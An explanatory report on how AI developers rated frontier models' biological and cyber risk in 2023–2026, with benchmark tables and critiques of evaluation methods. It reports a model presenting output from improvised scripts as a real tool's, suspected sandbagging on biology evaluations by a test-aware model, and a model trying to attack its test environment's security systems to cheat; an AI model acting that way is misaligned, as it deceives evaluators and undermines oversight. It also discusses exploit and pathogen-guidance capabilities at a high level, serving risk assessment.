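| Virology troubleshooting | 350 unpublished questions that combine text and images | Average 40% | Above the average, but no higher than earlier models |
| Protocol repair | 108 open-ended questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below both, but the highest of the models OpenAI compared |
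| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions that usually require hands-on experience or contacts in the field | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |

These scores do not clearly support a High rating. Even GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low in August 2024, scored above the human average on the virology test. The median expert still did better than ChatGPT agent on protocol repair. The tacit-knowledge result is the most worrying, because OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific had written those questions to test knowledge that people outside the field would struggle to get, and had never published them. But the questions were multiple-choice, and people in a laboratory have to work without a list of possible answers.

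OpenAI based its decision on an incremental improvement over models that were "already on the cusp", not on any single score. It argued that increases that seem minor one at a time can together move a model across the threshold. This reasoning addresses a weakness in comparing each model only with the previous one. A developer that finds a small difference every time may never raise the rating, however much its models have improved overall.

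The same argument makes the timing hard to justify from the scores. ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on many tests, so OpenAI could have used this reasoning in April, or waited for GPT-5 in August. A series of small steps can justify acting near the threshold, but it does not show which model crosses it, and OpenAI did not claim to have identified that model.

OpenAI invited seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. When they asked for knowledge or for help with a faulty protocol, its answers approached a subject matter expert's. It did worse on tasks that required it to act, such as using biological design software, partly because of technical faults and incomplete answers.

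The specialists thought that ChatGPT agent could compress days of research into minutes. They expected it to most help graduate students and researchers moving between fields, who already had laboratory experience and could judge what they read. Less experienced users, such as an undergraduate who knew some biology, would still lack practical skills. The model also gave wrong details that could set back even someone with some experience by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

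OpenAI's High threshold concerns meaningful help for novices, but the experts saw the clearest gains among people with more training. They also thought a resourceful, persistent novice could be a real threat. Whether ChatGPT agent met the threshold therefore depended on how many failed attempts a novice would tolerate, which none of OpenAI's tests measured.

SecureBio's independent testers, whose findings OpenAI included in its card, were more concerned about the new tools. They found that performance had improved on tasks that required gathering and analysing many sources, which they thought would be particularly useful to a malicious person, but had changed little on other tasks. In one computer-based exercise, the model had to get around an established safeguard and obtain a pathogen. It partly succeeded, and avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models. Two virologists also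 found that it was better than earlier models at handling single requests that combined background, experimental design, protocols and practical help.

SecureBio also ran into failures that were difficult to interpret. In one exercise, ChatGPT agent could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as if it came from the real one. This failure limits what the model could do for an attacker. The agent also apparently changed during SecureBio's testing. It had been searching and running code at length, but began to answer after a single reasoning step of around 15 seconds, and its scores on two sets of questions fell. This may only have limited what the testers got to see, which gave OpenAI some reason not to take low scores at face value.

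OpenAI did rule out a Critical rating. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, designed scenarios to test whether the model could help create novel biological threats. The model could bring together published work on the subject, but the specialists found no significant uplift in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous. They rated none of the sessions Critical.

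When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the version that reasons before answering as High in biology, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". Again, it did not claim to have shown that the model had this level of capability. The rating now covered OpenAI's main model as well as a specialised product, so the safeguards applied to many more people.

### Google DeepMind's alert

In August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons about problems for longer, had reached the company's alert threshold for weapons uplift. The model had detailed technical knowledge relevant to some scenarios. Google DeepMind took precautions while it continued its assessment, but did not report that the model had reached the critical capability level itself.

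In November it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that level. The model's answers were accurate and occasionally usable, but generally not novel, complete or detailed enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was then claiming that its best models fell below the comparable threshold.

The different ratings do not necessarily mean that Gemini 3 Pro was weaker at biology. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High even though its specialists had also found the model's help incomplete and sometimes wrong. Google DeepMind treated gaps in Gemini 3 Pro's help as a reason to rate the model below the company's risk threshold. The companies did not run the same tests on both models, so the ratings do not show which would have helped an attacker more.

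### From known weapons to novel ones

The precautionary ratings of 2025 concerned weapons that people already know how to make. In 2026 developers kept those ratings and turned their attention to the next threshold. Anthropic by then had separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, whereas for Claude Opus 4 it had only been unable to rule out the lower capability.

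OpenAI's language became firmer too. In July 2026 OpenAI was still "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry. In November it determined that both versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, "meet" the High threshold, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. By that wording, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 had a capability it had only failed to rule out in ChatGPT agent. The change of verb is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its view, particularly because a High rating requires safeguards in either case, but it matches Anthropic's move from doubt to a positive finding.

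OpenAI's framework sets the Critical threshold for biology much higher than the High threshold. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to complete the whole cycle of engineering and producing a biological threat without human intervention. Questions about repairing a known protocol provide little evidence of either ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) therefore separates the evaluations for High from those for Critical, and adds further assessments for information only.

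OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists the tests for another model that autumn, including protocol repair and virology troubleshooting, much as in 2025. It also includes tasks closer to research, such as predicting how a protein will function and working with a screen of how coronaviruses enter cells, where the answer may not exist in any manual.

thezvi summarised GPT-6.2's results as a slight decline on the High-level tests and a small net gain on the Critical-level ones. A slight decline need not threaten a High rating if earlier models had already passed the threshold, but it does mean that the firmer wording did not follow from a jump in these scores. He thought GPT-6.2 probably did not deserve a Critical rating, but he was not confident.

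The informational tests assessed original work more directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one, Bio-Probe, for which OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model had to estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis, and it could not have found the results online or learned them in training. With only 21 results, a few lucky or unlucky predictions could noticeably change the score. Another test, EUREKA-Bench, asked the model to develop new methods for prediction problems in biology. OpenAI graded the methods' accuracy and novelty separately, since an original method is of little use if it does not work.

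The outside group Sequitur Research tested the other route to Critical, in which a model does the laboratory work itself. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, work that would take several weeks in a real one. It designed the experiment, operated the instruments and had to recover from mistakes, with no further guidance once a run started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so good results would not transfer directly to someone in a makeshift laboratory. OpenAI also had no threshold for how much success would be concerning, which limited the test's usefulness for setting a rating.

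In the most direct test of new threats, two leading experts in pandemic science gave short, open-ended prompts to a version of the model without safeguards, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. OpenAI kept their specific findings secret, but overall the experts judged that the model was weak at this kind of work and struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats. That supports a rating below Critical, but the test imitated an attacker with little expertise, and the first part of the Critical threshold concerns what a model could do for an expert. Someone with more knowledge might ask better questions and recognise a promising answer that a beginner would miss.

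Other evidence was less consistent. Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had released in September. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no clear step up in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. A score this high is no longer evidence that a model can't help novices, and it is a poor guide to whether the model could invent a new pathogen.

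OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its low scores harder to interpret. thezvi suspected that the model had noticed the biology evaluations and underperformed on them, deliberately or not, and thought this best explained the conflicting results. An ordinary lack of progress in some parts of biology would also explain much of the pattern, and different tests often disagree for mundane reasons. But a rating below Critical depends on a model failing at some tasks, and if a model can hold back its ability, better prompts and longer sessions may not be enough to show that the failure is real.

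In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI wrote that it was beginning to prepare for crossing the Critical threshold in biology as well, and that it was working out four representative scenarios to guide its safeguards.

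## How did cyber ratings move from low to high and then to critical?

Cyber ratings rose later than biology ratings but went further. OpenAI rated most of its models Low for hacking until early 2025, began treating new ones as High in February 2026, and rated one Critical that September. Its biology rating had reached High seven months before its cyber rating did, and was still High in November 2026. OpenAI first rated models High in cyber as a precaution, as it had in biology, but it gave the Critical rating after a model had broken into well-protected software in OpenAI's own lab.

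| Model | Date | Cyber rating | Main evidence | Did the developer claim the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | None, no scale yet | Expert red-teaming | No, little better than existing tools |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | None | Trial with 62 people, no significant uplift | No |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low | 1% of professional capture-the-flag challenges | No, ruled out |
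| o1 | December 2024 | Low | 13% of professional challenges | No, ruled out |
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Better capture-the-flag results | Only at the Medium level |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Low | 2% of professional challenges | No, ruled out |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | Alert threshold reached | Google DeepMind's own hacking challenges | No, a warning only |
| o3 | April 2025 | Below High | 59% of professional challenges | No |
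| GPT-5 (thinking version) | August 2025 | Below High | No simulated network solved without hints | No, ruled out |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Below High | 76% on capture-the-flag challenges | No, but a warning about later models |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | Strong results on the tests for High | No, not ruled out |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | High | Found flaws, but could not complete attacks on hardened targets | Treated as High, Critical ruled out |
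| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Yes |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | Critical | 48.5% on a test of attacking real software | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | Critical | Abilities comparable to GPT-6 Cyber's | Rated at the same level as GPT-6 Astra |

### Little help for hackers in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card described a model that could help with parts of a hacker's work, such as drafting phishing emails and explaining some software flaws. The model was no better than existing tools for most of the technical steps, and it was worse at finding new flaws. Expert red-teamers made these judgments without giving a score that OpenAI could compare with a later model's.

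Meta measured uplift directly for Llama 3. It recruited 62 of its own staff, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each person attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Everyone used the model second, when practice should have improved their performance, so the lack of a significant improvement is more convincing. But with 31 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, just as OpenAI's biology trial could.

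OpenAI instead mostly tested how much hacking a model could do by itself. It gave GPT-4o 172 capture-the-flag challenges from high-school, collegiate and professional competitions. The model worked in a Linux system with standard security tools and had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones, and OpenAI rated its cyber risk Low.

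GPT-4o often began with a reasonable plan and corrected mistakes in its code. But it tended to stick with a failing approach, miss a key insight, or print files so large they filled its context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once). Several of these are problems with sustained work rather than gaps in knowledge, and later models became much better at it.

### Which capture-the-flag scores can be compared?

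OpenAI reported capture-the-flag results for each major release, but it changed the test several times.

| Model | Challenges | Attempts counted | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 172 | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1 (December 2024) | Over 100, all public | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Over 100, all public | 12 | 53% | 16% | 2% |
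| o3 (April 2025) | Same three levels | 12 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

Extra attempts raise a score even if the model is no better. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a challenge in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Going from 10 attempts to 12 adds less than 7 percentage points, even when *p* is about 9%, where the difference is largest. The high-school score rose by 34 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so the extra attempts explain only a small part of the increase.

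The effect of the new challenge set is harder to judge. In its card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) explained that nearly all the challenges required several steps and that a model could not solve them by copying textbook examples, which would tend to lower scores. But every challenge was public and came with at least a rough solution guide, so a model might have learned some answers in training. The published scores don't show which effect was larger.

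The o1 and GPT-4.5 results are the closest to a fair comparison. GPT-4.5 came out later and did slightly better on the easier challenges, but it solved far fewer of the professional ones. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, but OpenAI had trained o1, and not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering. The big gain on professional challenges came with o3, another reasoning model, which solved 59% of them.

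In the next published figures, OpenAI reported that its capture-the-flag results had improved from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. GPT-5's 27% is less than half of o3's score on professional challenges, although outside testers found GPT-5 better at hacking. OpenAI had probably changed the challenges or the scoring, so the two series should not be treated as a single trend.

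The rise from 27% to 76%, which took three months, is more informative because OpenAI itself compared the two scores. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, to condense its earlier work when its context window filled up, so that it could keep working. A full context window was one of the things that had stopped GPT-4o.

### The warnings of 2025

OpenAI first rated a model above Low for cyber in February 2025, when it gave deep research a Medium rating. Later that month it rated GPT-4.5 Low. The lower rating was consistent with GPT-4.5's results, which were worse than deep research's on most of the tests OpenAI used for its ratings.

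Two months later, OpenAI adopted its present framework, which has only the High and Critical levels. Its cyber ratings then no longer showed smaller improvements, such as a move from Low to Medium on the old scale. OpenAI placed o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all below High, even though their scores differed a lot.

Google DeepMind had raised an alert earlier, in spring 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift, which concerns help with high-impact attacks. The company did not think the model had reached the critical capability level, but it thought a revised version might within months, and it accelerated its work on safeguards. Its alert on biology followed a few months later.

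OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes tests on simulated computer networks, where a model has to find its own way from a starting point to a goal. The main GPT-5 reasoning model still could not complete any scenario without hints. With a rough plan to follow, it occasionally completed two of the simpler ones.

A smaller version of GPT-5 did better, completing one simple scenario without hints in two of 30 tries. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model tended to stop sooner. The test therefore measured persistence as well as skill, and a larger token budget can change such results considerably.

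The number of tries also affected the results. ChatGPT agent completed none of the simple scenarios in 16 tries at its launch in July. When OpenAI ran 30 tries in August, the agent completed one of them once. A model that succeeds once in 30 tries on average would fail all 16 about 58% of the time, so the August result did not mean that the agent had improved.

Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, tested GPT-5 on another 36 challenges. The model solved 17 of 18 easy ones, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The hard challenges gave OpenAI a set of relevant tasks that the model plainly could not do, which its biology tests no longer provided.

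By December, OpenAI was less confident about its coming models. It warned that some might reach High and said it was planning safeguards for that possibility, Infosecurity Magazine reported. It had given a similar warning about biology six months earlier, shortly before raising its biology rating.

### High, as a precaution

A model reaches High in cyber under OpenAI's framework if it removes a bottleneck that limits attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for flaws that attackers could use.

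In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, another coding model, as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule out that it did, which was almost the same reason it gave for ChatGPT agent in biology.

The rating soon extended beyond coding models. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* described GPT-5.4, released in March, as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. These built on the safeguards OpenAI had developed for GPT-5.3-Codex.

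For GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI again wrote that it was "treating" the models as High, but it described more definite abilities. The two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, could find software flaws and produce pieces of exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Without human help, they could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets, which have extra layers of protection so that one flaw is usually not enough to take control. OpenAI gave this limit as its reason for rating the models below Critical.

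### Why capture-the-flag challenges stopped being useful

A test is useful for a rating only if it separates models that a developer would treat differently. OpenAI had used its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, a test on known flaws in web applications, to assess High capability. By September 2026, it had retired both because models were scoring too close to the maximum (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

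A model could solve every capture-the-flag challenge and still be far from the Critical threshold. The challenges use planted flaws, whereas the threshold concerns flaws that nobody has found yet, in software that skilled engineers have spent years protecting.

OpenAI replaced the retired tests with several that use real software. The same card compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on most of them, so these comparisons are much fairer than those between the 2024 and 2025 capture-the-flag scores. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym figures come from the software developer Simon Willison.

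| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into exploits | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into complete exploits | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software, nearly all through undisclosed flaws | 1 solved | 10 solved |
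| FrontierCyber | Break real software and hardware in 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete 10 long attack scenarios | 6 solved | 9 solved |

Results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym differ largely because the two benchmarks are scored differently. ExploitBench gives a model credit for partial progress and counts its best results over five attempts. ExploitGym gives credit only if the model takes control of the target through the intended flaw.

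Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it, then recalled one from a later year and used that instead. An attacker could use this skill, but the test was meant to measure a different one.

OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended, so Astra could not have memorised them. Astra still took control of the target much more often than Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The set is small, and software makers will keep fixing and publishing flaws, so OpenAI will have to keep renewing it.

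Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. It also gave Astra 22 challenges of the same three types it had used for GPT-5 a year earlier. The average success rate rose from 35% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 49% to 100% in attacks on simulated networks. In avoiding detection, it hardly changed, from 51% to 52%. However, models may still have improved at avoiding detection, because GPT-5 was given 36 challenges and Irregular may have dropped the easier ones before testing Astra.

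### Critical

A model reaches Critical in cyber if it can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The results were only a few days old, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. Its firmer finding of 1 September drew on further tests.

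The strongest evidence came from tests on real products in OpenAI's lab. In most security research with AI, a human expert suggests where the model should look and stops it from wasting time. In these tests, OpenAI's experts could only check the results and keep the work safe. Astra got the source code, standard research tools, a goal and web access. It could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

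One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protected area and let it run commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the other target, a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

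A working attack is much clearer evidence than an answer to a biology question, but somebody still has to confirm what the model attacked. OpenAI's browser test had a false start, and the company would have overstated the result if it had stopped after 29 hours.

Irregular's findings were more mixed. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including a severe one in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because the model could not complete attacks on hardened targets. On Irregular's evidence alone, Astra might have stayed below Critical for a similar reason.

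OpenAI's own tests show that Astra could defeat hardened software, but they do not fully show that it could do so in *many* critical systems. OpenAI described complete attacks on two hardened products, a browser and an operating system, and presumably generalised from those and the many flaws Astra found elsewhere. That inference is reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-protected software in common use. However, outsiders cannot yet judge how hard the targets were, because OpenAI has withheld the products' names while their makers fix the flaws.

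A model can be rated Critical even if it fails most of the time. Astra failed more than half of the ExploitGym tasks. A developer worried about severe harm cares more about one dependable attack on a widely used system than about a high average success rate.

The rating also covers only what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. OpenAI tested models' inclinations separately by giving them very difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. OpenAI still planned its protections for Astra around both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions nobody had requested. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened those protections.

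### Two more Critical models

On 5 November OpenAI released a specialised version of Astra, which it introduced in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that the new model was rated Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's researchers used the new model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown.

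GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). If OpenAI ran the test the same way on all four models, specialised training added about 2 points to GPT-5.6 Sol and 6 points to Astra. Between generations, the general models' score rose by 12 points and the specialised models' score by 16. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the underlying models, and some of the rest may only reflect fewer refusals.

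OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to customers it had vetted and selected. Two weeks later, it released GPT-6.2, which it also rated Critical, to the general public. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* described the two models' cyber abilities as comparable and concluded that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. That is a sensible assumption for banks to plan around, but it does not follow from the rating. OpenAI rates what a model can do, and how much of that ability attackers can use depends on how well the safeguards hold.

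### Why cyber ratings rose later than biology ratings

In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology but not in cyber. Since the company, model and month were the same, the difference must come from the thresholds and the evidence.

Good advice may be enough for a High rating in biology, because the novice who receives it does the work. Advice counts for much less in cyber, where OpenAI's threshold describes a model that removes a bottleneck by automating the work. A model that could explain every kind of software flaw might still fall well short.

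That work also takes many steps, and small error rates add up. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the attack about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed about 82% of the time. Real models can notice a mistake and try again, so their results would not follow this calculation exactly. But the calculation helps explain why models could answer hard security questions long before they could complete an attack, and why their success rate then rose quickly. On Irregular's long scenarios, the average success rate went from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with Astra.

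Developers can also check cyber results directly, by safely testing on their own computers whether a model can break into a system. In biology, they can judge models only by written answers and stand-in tasks, and by mid-2025 models did too well on those for the results to be very reassuring. In cyber, OpenAI could keep setting harder tasks, and its models kept failing them until early 2026.

This advantage has limits, because a browser in a lab has no security team watching it and a real attacker needs more than a working exploit. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and real attacks provide some evidence of how much these limits matter.

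### Shown, or not ruled out?

The early Low ratings were based on models failing cyber tests. In February 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its results were probably lower bounds and that better tools or prompts could raise them substantially, but it still rated GPT-4.5 Low. The model had solved only 2% of professional challenges, which left a lot of room for error, though OpenAI did not estimate in the system card how much higher the score might have been with better tools.

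OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it was uncertain about the model's abilities, and the 7 August announcement about Astra was also based on uncertainty. Google DeepMind's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro was a weaker claim than either, because it concerned what a later version might do. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI kept its cautious wording but reported specific abilities that came close to the threshold.

OpenAI based Astra's Critical rating on demonstrated ability, though it had to generalise from a few targets. The company took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical capability to finding that Astra had it. The same step in biology took about sixteen months and was for a lower capability level. Outsiders can confirm some of the cyber findings, as Mozilla did when it assessed the Firefox flaws and shipped fixes for many of them.

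## Did the early assessments miss abilities the models already had?

The early assessments missed some abilities, but probably not enough to have changed any model's rating to High in 2023 or 2024. The first biology trials had several flaws that made models look less useful than they were. But GPT-4o's test scores clearly showed its knowledge of laboratory work, and OpenAI still rated the model Low. In cyber, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that tests with small computing budgets greatly underestimate the abilities of models from late 2025 onwards, and underestimate older models less.

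### What a retest has to show

Retesting an old model shows that the first assessment missed an ability only if testers change nothing except elicitation, the methods they use to draw out what the model can do. Researchers also have to check whether the new score would have changed the model's rating. If the score is still far below the threshold, the missed ability matters little.

Better elicitation would probably have had to add more than 58 percentage points to GPT-4o's score on professional capture-the-flag challenges to raise its cyber rating to High. GPT-4o solved 1% of the challenges, and OpenAI still rated o3 below High after it solved 59% of a different set. A smaller gain might have moved GPT-4o from Low to Medium, but OpenAI's policy would still have allowed its release.

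OpenAI repeated a cyber test on ChatGPT agent with more tries, and the result did not change the model's rating. AISI, RAND and Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, have retested models from 2024, but each used its own tasks, so their results are not directly comparable with the developers' original scores.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from other developers, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. None reached the lab's early-warning level for cyber. For biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most of the models had reached it.

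The cyber finding is weak evidence that the models lacked the ability, because the lab gave each model only one attempt at each of 40 professional-level challenges, with at most three submissions and 30 messages. OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4o similarly limited each attempt to 30 rounds of tool use. The results may be similar partly because both tests stopped the models early.

### Which way did the biology trials err?

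The RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024 were too small to detect a modest benefit. RAND's proposed remedies, such as using more models and researchers and reducing unwanted variability, would mainly have made the measurement more precise. Other features of the trials biased the results, and a larger sample would not have corrected that bias.

| Feature | Effect on the measured benefit |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools | Too low |
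| OpenAI's students and some of RAND's teams met refusals | Too low |
| Some people with access to GPT-4 never used it | Too low as a measure of what it could do |
| OpenAI's sessions lasted at most five hours | Slightly too low |
| Participants had training in how to prompt GPT-4 | Higher than an untrained attacker would get |
| OpenAI's experts used a version that did not refuse | Higher than the public model would give |
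| Participants only wrote answers | Too high as a guide to success in a laboratory |

The missing tools could have mattered a lot. OpenAI researchers later wrote that browsing substantially improves models' results on biology tests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). But the people in the GPT-4 trial could use the internet to look up what the model could not, so the lack of browsing probably lowered their scores less than it would lower the score of a model working alone.

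Refusals probably explain only part of the students' small gain. OpenAI found a refusal in about 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 and about 1% of the experts'. If each refusal wiped out the whole benefit of a conversation, the students' average gain in accuracy without refusals would have been about 0.28 points out of 10, instead of 0.25. Refusals may have reduced the gain by more than this, because students also spent time trying to get around the safeguards. However, in a second count, 28 of the students' responses and 17 of the experts' had a refusal or technical error, which suggests a smaller difference between the groups.

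The time limit had little direct effect, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish. The tasks were a bigger limitation because each took roughly 20 to 30 minutes on average, whereas someone trying to make a weapon might consult a model for months. RAND's teams had seven weeks, but they too produced only a plan.

On balance, these trials probably understated how much GPT-4 could help someone research and write an answer.

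The early assessments probably did not miss GPT-4o's knowledge. The model scored 69% on tacit laboratory knowledge. If the questions and scoring were similar, that was already within the range ChatGPT agent scored a year later (63% to 80%). The developers had seen this knowledge but did not think it was enough to make a novice dangerous.

### Could the models of 2024 already guide a novice?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published at the end of 2024, concluded from the available evidence that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack, compared with internet access alone. It cited a US national commission, which had reasoned that models offered no information that wasn't already online. However, a model can help a beginner without supplying new information, by picking out the relevant steps and answering questions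 about them. The paper also argued that information is only one part of an attack, because an attacker must make and release something before anyone is harmed.

Brent and McKelvey disputed the assumption that the remaining links would protect people. In their view, safety assessments relied too heavily on the barrier of tacit knowledge, which is skill gained from hands-on experience that people cannot easily put into words. If making a biological weapon requires such knowledge, a model that produces only words cannot supply it.

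Brent and McKelvey replied that what people call tacit knowledge can be broken into smaller capabilities, many of which a model can describe. Know-how is no longer tacit once someone has put it into words. Their main example was Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of their argument, he had no real scientific training and learned to do difficult chemical syntheses from material he found online. His notes record how he chose between methods and dealt with unexpected problems. They considered his work more complex than the molecular biology and cell culture involved in handling animal viruses.

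From such cases they drew up a list of "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures. They held dialogues with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. If that conclusion is right, OpenAI's Low rating for GPT-4o was wrong.

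The Breivik case shows that a determined person without training can sometimes do difficult technical work. But he did it without a language model, so the internet may be enough for such a person, and the case does not show how much a model would add. Brent and McKelvey also chose someone who succeeded, and we cannot tell from one success how many others tried and failed.

The comparison between chemistry and virology is also open to doubt, because complexity is only one obstacle in a laboratory. A person growing cells may not notice a problem for days, and may then be unable to tell which step caused it. A model can list the likely causes, but the user has to observe and report the right details.

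The dialogues are stronger evidence, because they concern the models directly. They show that someone who asked suitable questions could get accurate guidance. A novice might ask worse questions or fail to notice a wrong answer. Specialists who tested ChatGPT agent in 2025 found that its mistakes could waste months of work even for someone with some experience. A dialogue also can't measure uplift, because it includes no comparison with what the same user would have achieved from published protocols.

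Wet-lab results also count against the strongest version of the claim. In a later trial, novices using mid-2025 models did not complete significantly more of the laboratory work than novices with only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. But if these newer models did not reliably enable novices to complete laboratory work, models from 2024 probably could not either.

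Brent and McKelvey made another criticism that holds up better. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they wrote that existing benchmarks overlook how models can help skilled people as well as beginners. Experts gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 trial, though the experts used a less restricted model, and the specialists who tested ChatGPT agent expected a similar pattern. An assessment that tests only whether a novice could succeed might therefore miss the people a model helps first.

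This dispute is about how much a model's knowledge helps someone working in a laboratory. Developers can disagree about that even when they look at the same score, so better prompts or a longer test would not settle it.

### More tokens or a newer model?

Researchers can measure hidden ability more directly in cyber, by giving a model a larger token budget and checking whether it completes the task. AISI measures progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates this horizon at two token budgets, for one recent model and for the best models at the time.

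| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Gain from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | 6 times |
| Best models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 7 times |
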